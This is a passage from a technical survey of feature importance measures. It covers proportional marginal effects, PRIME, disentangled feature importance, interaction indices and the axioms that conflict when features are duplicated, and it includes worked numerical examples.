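Herin and colleagues wanted a measure that is complete, has no negative scores, and gives proxies a score of zero. They built on PMVD (proportional marginal variance decomposition), which Barry Feldman had developed for linear regression. Like LMG, PMVD averages over the orders of the features, but it weights some orders more heavily than others. Shapley described his equal treatment of all orders as reflecting "ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players".

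Proportional marginal effects, or PME, extend PMVD to nonlinear functions. Imagine removing the features one at a time until none are left, and charging each feature for the explained variance lost when it goes. Let $t(A)$ be the explained variance lost by removing the whole group $A$, which is the total Sobol' index of that group. Each removal order gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{t(A_1)\,t(A_2)\cdots t(A_p)},$$

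where $A_k$ contains the first $k$ features removed. Orders that start with unimportant features therefore get more weight.

In the running example, removing $X_2$ first costs 0.64 and removing $X_1$ first costs 2.56, so the two orders have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If $X_2$ goes first, the later removal of $X_1$ costs the remaining 6.76. The score of $X_1$ is

$$0.8 \times 6.76 + 0.2 \times 2.56 = 5.92,$$

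and $X_2$ gets the other 1.48. These scores are in the ratio 4 to 1, the same as the total Sobol' indices. This holds for any two features, because the formula simplifies to

$$\phi_1 = \frac{t(\{1\})}{t(\{1\}) + t(\{2\})}\,t(\{1,2\}).$$

In the proxy variant, removing $X_2$ does not reduce the explained variance, so $X_2$ gets zero and $X_1$ gets the whole total. (The weights then involve a division by zero, so Herin and colleagues replace the zeros with a small number and let it shrink toward zero.) If the rule instead divided the total in proportion to what each feature explains alone, the proxy would get 0.26, even more than its Shapley effect.

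| Scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Running example | Share of the 2.4 | Correlation −0.6 | Proxy variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley effects, LMG, conditional SAGE | 4.66, 2.74 | 0.66, 1.74 | 2.26, 0.34 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| Marginal SAGE | 5.2, 2.2 | 1.2, 1.2 | 2.8, −0.2 | 1, 0 |
| PME, PMVD | 5.92, 1.48 | 1.92, 0.48 | 2.08, 0.52 | 1, 0 |

With two standardised features in a linear model, PME always divides the total explained variance in proportion to the squared coefficients. This preserves the ratio that linear agreement requires, but not the scores themselves, because they must add up to a total that changes with the correlation. Because PME differs from the Shapley value, it also can't satisfy all the Shapley axioms. It violates additivity over games, since the shares calculated for two games separately don't generally add up to the shares for their sum.

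*Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023), a study of radiation doses to organs during CT scans, recommends using the two measures together. A feature with a large Shapley effect and a proportional marginal effect of zero is probably a proxy, and neither measure alone would reveal this.

### PRIME

PME was designed for computer models whose output contains no noise. With noisy data, the estimated loss from removing an irrelevant feature is rarely exactly zero, and dividing by such losses can be unstable. PME also needs an estimate for every subset of features. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called PRIME.

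PRIME first selects features and then calculates PME for the selected ones only:

1. Rank the features with a penalised linear regression and choose a starting set.
2. Repeatedly add the feature that most increases the estimated explained variance, as long as the increase exceeds a margin for sampling error.
3. Repeatedly remove features whose loss would be within that margin.
4. Treat the variance that the remaining features can't explain as noise, subtract it, and calculate PME. All other features get zero.

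If the selected set predicts as well as all the features together, the selection doesn't change the true PME scores. This result assumes a unique smallest set of this kind, which rules out exact copies.

Selecting features and then computing ordinary Shapley effects would not be enough. In one of Cho and Joseph's examples, the function is $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, and $X_3$ has correlation 0.9 with $X_1$. A perfect selection procedure would keep $X_3$ because the function uses it. The Shapley effect of $X_3$ is 20% of the total, while its PME is 0.00005%.

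PRIME estimates the variance explained by a subset of features by comparing each case with others that have similar values of those features. Earlier estimators treated all variation in the outcome among such neighbours as unexplained, although some of it arises because their feature values still differ slightly. PRIME removes this part by fitting a small linear regression within each neighbourhood. For the function $u + u^2$ on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, this reduces the variance wrongly counted as unexplained from 0.089 to 0.006.

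Cho and Joseph tested the method on a standard nonlinear function of five features. They added a proxy for each feature and compared PRIME with a version of PME with a simple noise correction. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute errors in the scores, relative to the total.

| Correlation with proxies, cases | PRIME | PRIME without selection | Noise-corrected PME |
|---|---|---|---|
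| 0, 100 cases | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 0.9, 100 cases | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 0.9, 500 cases | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

PRIME had the smallest error in all nine settings tested. Most of the improvement came from better estimation, since PRIME without selection did almost as well. Selection mainly saved time, because it typically left 32 subsets to evaluate instead of 1,024. With 100 cases and a correlation of 0.9, PRIME gave the proxies zero importance in most runs, whereas average absolute SHAP values from boosted trees gave every proxy some importance.

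They also applied the methods to 1,030 measurements of concrete strength. PRIME ranked the ratio of water to binder and the concrete's age highest, which fits engineering knowledge, while the noise-corrected PME usually gave the ratio little importance. The SHAP values agreed with PRIME on the top three features but gave every other ingredient some importance, which Cho and Joseph suspect is unrealistic. This can't be checked against the data, because nobody knows which ingredients truly have no effect. A zero from PRIME doesn't show that an ingredient is irrelevant, because PRIME also gives zero to weak features that its selection step misses.

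### Disentangled feature importance

Du and colleagues want proxies to receive credit, so they replace the correlated features with independent ones, score those, and pass the scores back to the original features. They call this disentangled feature importance (DFI).

For the running example, the procedure works as follows. The first step finds independent standard normal features $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ that are as close as possible to the originals in average squared distance. This is an optimal transport problem, and its solution is

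$$X_1 = 0.95Z_1 + 0.32Z_2, \qquad X_2 = 0.32Z_1 + 0.95Z_2.$$

In terms of the new features, the regression function is $2.21Z_1 + 1.58Z_2$. Since they are independent, there is no covariance term, and their LOCO scores of 4.9 and 2.5 add up to 7.4. The last step weights each score by the squared sensitivity of the original feature to the new one. These weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so $X_1$ gets

$$0.9 \times 4.9 + 0.1 \times 2.5 = 4.66,$$

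and $X_2$ gets 2.74. For a linear function of two standard normal features, DFI always equals the Shapley effect. With more features they can differ slightly. If $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$ and three normal features all have correlations of 0.5, each unused feature gets 0.102 from DFI and 0.097 from the Shapley value.

For nonlinear functions, the general formula is

$$\phi_{X_l} = \sum_j E\Bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-j})\Bigl(\frac{\partial S_l}{\partial z_j}(Z)\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

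where $\eta(Z)$ is the best prediction of $Y$ from the new features and $S_l(Z)$ is the average value of $X_l$ given $Z$. Unlike Shapley effects, DFI doesn't need a model for every subset, and unlike conditional permutation, it doesn't need the distribution of each feature given the others.

Du and colleagues prove that a feature scores zero if the regression function does not depend on it and it is independent of the other features. In linear models with standardised normal features, the scores are complete. Under smoothness conditions, if the true score is not zero, the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, which gives confidence intervals. In simulations, widened nominal 90% intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time for irrelevant features that were independent of the rest.

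Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that DFI satisfies the minimal axiom only for the new features. When $Y = 5X_1 + \varepsilon$ and $X_2$ has correlation 0.8 with $X_1$, the true DFI scores are 17 and 8, so $X_2$ gets almost a third of the total even though it is unused. Du and colleagues accept this because they don't intend the scores for selecting features. They have in mind data such as their 611 HIV samples, where 832 features in 14 groups describe the virus and the outcome is resistance to an antibody. Several groups measure overlapping aspects of the site where the antibody binds. LOCO would treat much of this information as redundant, while DFI gives high scores to several of the overlapping groups.

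Their defence of crediting proxies doesn't cover every case, though. One of their simulations reuses Verdinelli and Wasserman's fourth design, where $Y = 5X_1 + \varepsilon$ and $X_2$ is $3X_1^2$ plus noise. DFI gave $X_2$ some importance, which they justify on the grounds that $X_2$ reveals the size of $X_1$. But knowing the size of $X_1$ without its sign doesn't help to predict $Y$, and the true Shapley effect of $X_2$ is zero.

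The scores also depend on how the analyst constructs the independent features. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the running example are identical, so the explained variance is 9. Each feature gets 4.5 if we take the limit of the calculation above as the correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues instead use the shared value as one new feature and pure noise as the other, which gives each original feature 9. For this reason, they describe DFI as a family of measures and advise analysts to report which construction they used and check whether another would change the conclusions.

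## How measures treat interactions

Additive recovery applies only to models without interactions, so measures that satisfy it can treat interactions in any way. For example, the variance of a feature's partial dependence curve and half its permutation importance both equal $\operatorname{Var}(f_j(X_j))$ in an additive model. But they differ for $f(x) = x_1 + c\,x_2x_3$ with independent standard normal features. With $c = 3$, the first measure gives the three features scores of 1, 0 and 0, while the second gives 1, 9 and 9. The difference for $X_2$ and $X_3$ is $c^2$, which has no upper limit.

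### Main effects and interactions

The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) writes a function as a constant plus one term for each group of features:

$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

The one-feature terms are called main effects, and the others are interactions. If the features are independent, each term has an explicit formula, which Wassily Hoeffding found in 1948:

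$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,E[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T].$$

For a pair of features, the interaction term is the average prediction given both features, minus the averages given each feature alone, plus the overall average. The terms are then uncorrelated, so their variances $\nu_S$ add up to the variance of $f$.

Several measures differ only in what they do with these variances. As Cho and Joseph set out, the first-order index of feature $j$, which is the variance that $j$ explains alone, keeps only the main effect $\nu_j$. The total Sobol' index adds the full variance of every interaction that involves $j$. The Shapley effect splits each interaction equally among its members:

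$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \ni j} \frac{\nu_S}{|S|}.$$

With independent features, permutation importance is twice the total Sobol' index.

These measures can differ widely, as they do for the product $x_1x_2$ of two independent standard normals. The average prediction is zero whether or not we know one of the features, so there are no main effects and the interaction accounts for all the variance, which is 1. The first-order indices are 0 each, the Shapley effects one half each, the total Sobol' indices 1 each and the permutation importances 2 each. An analyst who screened features by their first-order indices would discard both, although the function depends on both.

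How much of a function counts as interaction also depends on the data. If both features have a mean of 3 instead of 0, the product $x_1x_2$ equals $9 + 3z_1 + 3z_2 + z_1z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the deviations from the mean. Each main effect now has a variance of 9, and the interaction's share of the variance falls from 100% to 5%.

### What correlation breaks

Now let the two features have mean 0 and correlation $r$. Permutation importance compares $X_1X_2$ with $X_1'X_2$, where $X_1'$ is an independent draw. Since $E[X_1^2X_2^2] = 1 + 2r^2$ for standard normals,

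$$E\bigl[(X_1'X_2 - X_1X_2)^2\bigr] = 1 + (1 + 2r^2) = 2 + 2r^2.$$

The cross term vanishes because $X_1'$ has mean zero. So permutation importance is not correlation-free once features interact.

| Score of each feature in $x_1x_2$ | Correlation 0 | Correlation $r$ | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0 | $2r^2$ | 0.72 |
| Shapley effect | 0.5 | $(1+r^2)/2$ | 0.68 |
| Total Sobol' index (LOCO) | 1 | $1-r^2$ | 0.64 |
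| Permutation importance | 2 | $2+2r^2$ | 2.72 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of partial dependence curve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With independent features, the first-order index is at most the Shapley effect, which is at most the total Sobol' index. At a correlation of 0.6, this order reverses.

Hoeffding's formula also fails when the features are correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, it gives main effects of $0.6(x_j^2 - 1)$ and an interaction term that is correlated with them. The variances of the two main effects and the interaction add up to 1.88, but the variance of the product is 1.36.

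Generalised versions of the decomposition require only a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features, but terms for different features may be correlated. For the product, this gives main effects of about $0.44(x_j^2 - 1)$, with a variance of 0.39 each, and an interaction with a variance of 0.30. The remaining 0.28 comes from the covariance between the two main effects and belongs to neither feature alone.

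These decompositions need the data to cover enough combinations of feature values. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires the joint density to stay above a fixed fraction of the density the features would have if groups of them were independent. Even correlated normal features fail this condition. At a correlation of 0.6, the ratio of the two densities at $(3, -3)$ is about two in a million, and it keeps falling farther out in that direction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the product still has a decomposition.

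Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, assume that the features lie in a bounded box where the density is never close to zero or infinite. They then construct an explicit set of functions, each a polynomial divided by the density of the features involved, so the terms can be found by regression. Earlier work had shown that the terms exist but had not given such a construction. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023), for example, characterises them through oblique projections, which replace the orthogonal projections that suffice when features are independent.

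*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) proves that a decomposition always exists for categorical features, but it is guaranteed to be unique only if every combination of categories can occur. For example, if the features are gender and pregnancy and there are no pregnant men, only three of the four combinations occur. An additive function can match any three predictions, so the data can't determine whether the model has an interaction. In such cases Ferrere and colleagues prefer the simplest decomposition, which is a reasonable convention but isn't evidence that the model has no interaction.

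### Scoring groups of features

A list of scores for single features can't show which features interact. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) gives the example of a film review containing the phrase "not a bad movie". The model classified the review as positive, and deleting either "not" or "bad" would have made the classification negative, but LIME gave both words strongly negative scores.

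Interaction indices score groups as well as single features, usually up to some maximum size $k$. They start from a game $v$, like the Shapley value, and measure the joint effect of a pair by

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T),$$

where $T$ is the set of features already present. This is zero if adding $j$ has the same effect with and without $i$. Larger groups have a similar formula.

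The joint effect also depends on the removal method. The model in the running example has no interactions, and at $(1, 1)$ marginal removal gives the pair a joint effect of 0, but conditional removal gives $3 - 2.6 - 2.2 + 0 = -1.8$.

With single features, linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency leave only the Shapley value. With groups, these axioms allow many indices, because they don't determine what to do with interactions among more than $k$ features. The main proposals settle this differently:

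- The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, adds an interaction distribution axiom. If a game has value only when all members of a large group are present, groups smaller than $k$ get nothing from it, and groups of size $k$ share it.
- Faith-Shap, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, requires the scores to be the best approximation to the whole game, in the sense of a weighted least-squares fit. The four axioms then determine the weights.
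- The older Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency and uses a recursive axiom that derives the scores of groups from those of smaller ones.
- The generalised Banzhaf value also gives up efficiency. It averages a group's joint effect over all subsets of the other features with equal weight. Patel and colleagues prove that it is the only index satisfying symmetry, monotonicity, a condition that fixes the score of the full set, and generalised 2-efficiency.

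Generalised 2-efficiency requires that when an analyst merges two features into one, such as a day and a month into a date, the merged feature's score equals the sum of the two separate scores. The same must hold for groups that contain the merged feature.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare indices on the game $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where each $x_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. If $c = 6$, each feature is worth 1 alone, any pair is worth 2, and all three together are worth 9. With $k = 2$, each index has to express the three-way interaction through single features and pairs.

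| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Generalised Banzhaf value | 2.5 | 3 | 16.5 |

The Shapley-Taylor index adds the features in random order and averages each pair's joint effect, measured just before the first of the two is added. This effect is 6 if the third feature is already present and 0 otherwise. The third feature comes first in a third of the orders, so the pair gets 2. The generalised Banzhaf value instead gives equal weight to the cases with and without the third feature, so the pair gets 3.

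The Banzhaf values add up to far too much, but they pass the merging test. Merging features 1 and 2 gives a feature with a Banzhaf value of 5, the sum of their separate values of 2.5 each. The merged feature's Shapley value is also 5, but the separate Shapley values of features 1 and 2 add up to 6.

Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer the Shapley-Taylor scores because each feature keeps its own coefficient of 1. They object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions, and that subtracting these from the Shapley values leaves main effects of $1 - c/3$, which can be negative. By their own definition, the main effects should be $1 - c/6$. The corrected numbers are the Faith-Shap scores in this game, so the objection also applies to Faith-Shap.

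Tsai and colleagues would answer that the scores should describe the whole game. Adding up the Faith-Shap scores gives 0 for a single feature and 3 for a pair, each wrong by 1. Adding up the Shapley-Taylor scores gives the right value for a single feature but 4 for a pair, which is wrong by 2. The total squared error is 6 for Faith-Shap and 12 for Shapley-Taylor.

The Faith-Shap paper gives a stronger example. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, but every pair in the team loses 0.2 through poor cooperation, so the full team produces $11 - 55 \times 0.2 = 0$. The Shapley-Taylor index is zero for every person and every pair, because nobody produces anything alone and the full team's output is also zero. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair $-0.191$, close to the values of 1 and $-0.2$ used to set up the game.

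A majority vote among three people favours neither index so clearly. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each voter 0 and each pair one third, while Faith-Shap gives each voter one third and each pair 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues think a majority vote is entirely a matter of interaction, and criticise the Shapley interaction index for giving the pairs zero. But each voter raises the number of votes by one, so a score of one third per voter is also a fair description. When Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap conflict, a practical response is to raise $k$, because they agree if the game's interactions involve at most $k$ features.

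Researchers can also fit the game with equal weight on every subset, which gives Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of the Banzhaf value. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses this kind of fit for features extracted from inside language models, and defines interaction strength as the share of variance the fit leaves unexplained. A share of 0.05 means adding up the individual effects reproduces 95% of the variation in behaviour.

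### Repeating Integrated Gradients

For differentiable models, Butler and colleagues extend their test for additivity, which applies Integrated Gradients twice, into scores for groups. Write $A_i f$ for the attribution of feature $i$ as a function of the inputs. The second-order attribution is then $a_{ij} = A_iA_jf$, and a third application gives scores for triples. The order of application doesn't matter, and the scores are complete at every level:

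$$\sum_j a_{ij} = a_i, \qquad \sum_{i,j} a_{ij} = f(x) - f(r),$$

where $r$ is the baseline. The second-order scores match an earlier method called Integrated Hessians.

The scores $a_{ii}$ can include part of an interaction, so they are easy to misread as main effects. For the product $x_1x_2$ with a baseline of 0, the first application gives each feature $x_1x_2/2$, and the second gives $x_1x_2/4$ for each of $a_{11}$, $a_{12}$, $a_{21}$ and $a_{22}$. Half of the prediction is therefore assigned to single features, although the function has no part that depends on one feature alone. A nonzero mixed score does indicate an interaction.

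Butler and colleagues tested the method on a function of eight features containing two three-way products and one two-way product. They fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible smooth model, to 500 noisy observations. The second- and third-order scores recovered the pattern of interactions. Because the features were independent and the model fitted well, the test shows that the calculation works but doesn't show whether it would find the true interactions in correlated data.

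### How much an additive summary loses

Many users never look at interactions and read only one curve per feature. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* shows exactly what this costs when the features are independent. A centred partial dependence curve is then the same as the main effect $f_j$. Every interaction is uncorrelated with every function of one feature, so no choice of curves could capture any part of it. This is why the sum of the curves is the best additive summary. Its loss is the share of the model's variance that comes from interactions:

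$$1 - R^2_{\text{add}} = \frac{\sum_{|S| \ge 2}\nu_S}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}.$$

The paper's simulations with independent features were designed so that the additive share ranged from 100% down to 25.5%. Rescaling the curves can't improve the summary when features are independent, and it changed the accuracy by less than half a percent for three of the four model types.

With correlated features, partial dependence can miss much of what an additive summary could capture. For $x_1x_2$ at a correlation of 0.6, both partial dependence curves are flat, so their sum reproduces none of the variance. The main effects from the generalised decomposition reproduce 78%. Accumulated local effects and marginal SHAP values averaged over cases with the same $x_j$ both give the curve $0.3(x_j^2 - 1)$ for each feature, and the sum of the two features' curves reproduces 70%. This may help explain why SHAP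 did better than partial dependence on real data.

On the 13 real datasets, the summed partial dependence curves reproduced 70% of the variance of the models' predictions on average, compared with 71% for accumulated local effects, 80% for SHAP and 54% for LIME. Rescaling each curve raised these figures to 81%, 81%, 82% and 76%. Rescaling adds no interaction terms, but it recovered at least a third of the 30% that partial dependence missed, so interactions don't account for all of that gap.

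Other measurements suggest that fitted models are often close to additive. Ferrere and colleagues applied their decomposition for continuous features to several types of model on six datasets. Main effects, alone or with pairwise interactions, reproduced between 85% and 100% of the variance of the predictions. Part of the shortfall is estimation error. On California house prices, the decomposition recovered only 94% of the variance of a neural additive model, which has no interactions.

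*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) decomposed boosting models for 35 regression tasks. The median shares of variance were 95% for main effects, 5.7% for pairs and 0.8% for larger groups. (The shares can add up to more than 100% when features are dependent.)

Interactions that explain a small share of the variance can matter a lot for accuracy. Removing the interactions among three or more features raised the typical prediction error by a median of 4.1%, but on one task the error became about 20 times as large. Large increases like this can happen when a model is very accurate. If its squared error is 0.1% of the variance, dropping an interaction worth 0.8% raises the squared error to 0.9%, which is nine times as large, and triples the typical error.

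## Duplicate features and axioms that cannot hold together

Suppose a model has a single feature, $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, which explains 1 unit of variance and scores 1. An analyst then adds an exact copy of $X_1$ to the data. The copy adds no information about the outcome. The score of $X_1$ could fall by half, vanish or stay at 1, and each answer follows from a reasonable axiom:

- Completeness makes the two scores add up to 1, and symmetry makes them equal, so each is 0.5.
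- Under the minimal axiom, both score 0, because each copy makes the other unnecessary.
- Duplication invariance says that adding a copy must not change any existing score. Either feature could be the original, so both score 1.

No measure can meet more than one of these conditions. Halving the score makes sense when dividing a total among features, and a score of zero makes sense when deciding whether one column can be removed. Keeping the score makes sense for a scientist who wants to know which quantities are related to the outcome, regardless of how many times each was measured.

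Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by ruling out exact copies, but a near-copy with a correlation of 0.99 still cuts the LOCO score of $X_1$ from 1 to 0.02. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) points out the same problem in research on who benefits from a treatment.

### The largest gain over any subset

Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* that a feature should keep its score when duplicates are added, if the aim is to explain the data. They imagine a biologist who suspects that one biochemical pathway causes a disease and therefore measures many molecules from it. With Shapley values, the extra measurements lower each molecule's score, so the biologist may overlook the pathway.

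Their measure, MCI, starts from a game $v$ in which adding features never lowers the value of a subset. It rests on three axioms:

- Marginal contribution: a feature's score is at least what it adds to all the other features, which is its LOCO score if $v$ is explained variance.
- Elimination: deleting features from the dataset can't raise the scores of those that remain.
- Minimalism: no other measure that meets the first two axioms gives any feature a lower score.

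The only measure that satisfies all three is the largest gain that the feature brings to any subset:

$$I(j) = \max_{S}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

To see why, take the subset $S$ where adding $j$ gives the largest gain, and delete every feature outside $S$ except $j$. In this smaller dataset, the marginal contribution axiom requires $j$'s score to be at least $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$. By the elimination axiom, putting the deleted features back can't lower that score. So every measure that meets both axioms scores $j$ at least as high as the formula does. The formula also meets both axioms, so it is the smallest such measure.

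Elimination is the most important of the three axioms here. Its rationale is that a feature may be valuable only in combination with certain others, as with the two coins from earlier. Shapley effects violate it in the running example, because deleting $X_1$ raises the score of $X_2$ from 2.74 to 4.84. Minimalism mainly serves to choose among the remaining measures, since doubling every MCI score would still satisfy the other two axioms.

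| Scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the running example | Original data | One extra copy of $X_1$ | Four extra copies of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley effects | 4.66, 2.74 | 2.68, 2.04 | 1.21, 1.34 |
| LOCO | 2.56, 0.64 | 0, 0.64 | 0, 0.64 |
| MCI | 6.76, 4.84 | 6.76, 4.84 | 6.76, 4.84 |

With enough copies, the Shapley effect of $X_1$ drops below that of $X_2$. Catav and colleagues give a similar example with three binary features, where $Y$ is true if $f_1$ and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ are true. With mutual information (how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the outcome) as $v$, the Shapley values of $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. After three copies of $f_1$ are added, they become 0.15, 0.18 and 0.18. The MCI scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 with or without the copies.

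In their other example, the outcome equals $X_1$, and the remaining features are proxies that each have a correlation of 0.5 with it. As the number of proxies grows, the Shapley value of $X_1$ tends to zero, although $X_1$ predicts the outcome perfectly. This is less worrying than it looks, because $X_1$ still ranks far ahead. With 100 proxies, it scores 0.11 and each proxy only about 0.009. MCI gives 1 to $X_1$ and 0.25 to each proxy, however many there are.

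MCI violates completeness because its scores add up to at least the total and often to more (11.6 instead of 7.4 in the running example). It also violates additive recovery. If the second part of the running example becomes $5X_2$, the score of $X_1$ rises from 6.76 to 25, because $X_1$ now carries more information about the outcome through its correlation with $X_2$.

In an earlier version of *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) tested the measure on 50 genes from 571 patients with four subtypes of breast cancer. They first scored how well each method ranked genes with a known link to breast cancer near the top, where 1 is perfect. Then they added three copies of each method's top gene and measured how much the ranking changed, where 0 means no change.

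| Method | Quality, top 3 | Quality, top 20 | Change after copying, top 3 | Change after copying, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Shapley value | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Each gene alone | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Leaving one gene out | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

MCI is duplication invariant by construction, so the copying test mostly confirms a theorem. Scoring each gene alone did almost as well as MCI on quality and slightly better on stability, with much less computation. Catav and colleagues conclude that the genes in this dataset probably don't interact much. That is plausible, but if so, the experiment couldn't show the main advantage of MCI over testing each feature alone.

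### Removing the overlap first

MCI can also give credit to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, describe a case in which smoking causes cancer and also makes people chew more gum, while doctors recommend gum for earache. Earache is unrelated to cancer, but among people who chew gum, those without an earache are more likely to be smokers, so earache helps predict cancer once gum chewing is known.

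Suppose $X_1$ (smoking) and $X_2$ (earache) are independent standard normals, the outcome equals $X_1$, and gum chewing equals $X_1 + X_2$. Gum chewing alone explains half of the outcome's variance, and adding earache explains the rest. So earache has an MCI score of 0.5, even if smoking is also in the dataset. Without the gum column, its score would be 0. Adding that column therefore makes an irrelevant feature look important, even though the column contains no new information, since it is an exact function of the other two features.

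Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, propose axioms that rule this out. They keep the elimination axiom and add two more:

- Redundant information: adding a feature that is a function of the existing ones must not change their scores, and a duplicate must score the same as its original.
- Blood relation: a feature scores above zero if and only if it causes the outcome, the outcome causes it, or the two share a common cause, directly or through other variables.

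Their measure, UMFI, first strips the other features of everything they have in common with feature $j$. Call the result $S_j$. It must be a function of the original features, be independent of feature $j$, and together with $j$ preserve all the information about the outcome. The score is then

$$U(j) = v(S_j \cup \{j\}) - v(S_j).$$

For jointly normal features, linear regression removes the other features' dependence on the one being scored. In the running example, scoring $X_1$ means replacing $X_2$ with $X_2 - 0.6X_1$, which explains 0.64 units of variance. Adding $X_1$ brings the total to 7.4, so $X_1$ scores 6.76. An extra copy of $X_1$ would not change this score, because nothing would be left of it after the regression. In the smoking example, removing earache from gum chewing leaves smoking, which already predicts the outcome perfectly, so earache scores zero.

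For a linear function of jointly normal features, UMFI with explained variance equals the variance each feature explains alone. UMFI and MCI can differ when correlated features interact. For the product $x_1x_2$ at a correlation of 0.6, MCI gives each feature 0.72 of the total variance of 1.36, while UMFI gives each the full 1.36. Janssen and colleagues argue that MCI underestimates such features because the subset that maximizes a feature's contribution tends to leave out anything that overlaps with it.

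They prove that UMFI meets all three axioms if the data are jointly normal, $v$ is based on mutual information, and every independence in the data reflects the causal structure (no two causal effects happen to cancel). They don't claim this holds in general. Outside the normal case, it may be impossible to tell whether the stripping removed all the dependence or destroyed useful information. But UMFI is much faster than MCI because it needs one stripping step per feature instead of a model for every subset.

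The blood relation axiom also conflicts with the minimal axiom. If a proxy shares a cause with the outcome, the blood relation axiom requires its score to be above zero, but the minimal axiom requires it to be zero. If the dataset contains only earache and gum chewing, the blood relation axiom requires a score of zero for earache, but the minimal axiom requires a nonzero score because earache improves the prediction.

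### Scoring correlated features together

Another option is to stop asking how much credit each copy deserves and score them as a group. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, do this for additive models. A common importance measure for these models is the average absolute value of a feature's centred curve, $E|f_j(X_j)|$. For a group $G$, they add the curves before taking the absolute value:

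$$I_G = E\Bigl|\sum_{j \in G} f_j(X_j)\Bigr|.$$

This requires no retraining, and the analyst can choose groups, including overlapping ones, after fitting the model. The group's score never exceeds the sum of its members' scores.

In a test of the measure on a million simulated cases, a feature $x$ was uniform between 0 and 10 and the outcome was whether $x$ plus some noise exceeded 5. The fitting algorithm splits the signal equally between identical features, so when a copy of $x$ was added, each got half the signal, and their score as a group was about twice the score of either one. Adding a copy halves each feature's importance but leaves the group's unchanged, which resolves the question about copies as long as the analyst knows which features belong together.

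Group scores are less intuitive when the features in a group have opposing effects. In another simulation, the outcome was whether $x$ exceeded a second feature $z$. When $z$ was independent of $x$, the pair scored slightly more than either feature alone. When $z$ was close to $x$, the two curves nearly cancelled in most cases, and the pair scored less than either feature alone.

The running example shows the same effect. $X_1$ scores 1.60 and $X_2$ scores 0.80 at any correlation, in line with additive recovery. The pair scores 2.17 at a correlation of 0.6 but 1.29 at −0.6. So the group score measures how much the group's combined contribution varies, and a low score does not mean an analyst could drop the whole group without loss.

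### Local against global, model against data

Scores for single features can also be inconsistent across different kinds of explanation. Harel and colleagues distinguish four settings, because scores can be local or global and can explain either the model or the data. Hardly any method provides local scores for the data, which a patient would want in order to learn which of their own characteristics caused a stroke.

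Harel and colleagues hoped to derive the missing setting from the others by requiring two kinds of consistency. Consistency between local and global scores requires the global value of every subset to be the average of its local values, and each feature's global score to be the average of its local scores. They prove that this requirement is incompatible with the MCI axioms.

A population with two equally common cases is enough to show why:

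| Value of | Case A | Case B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $f_1$ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| MCI of $f_0$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MCI of $f_1$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

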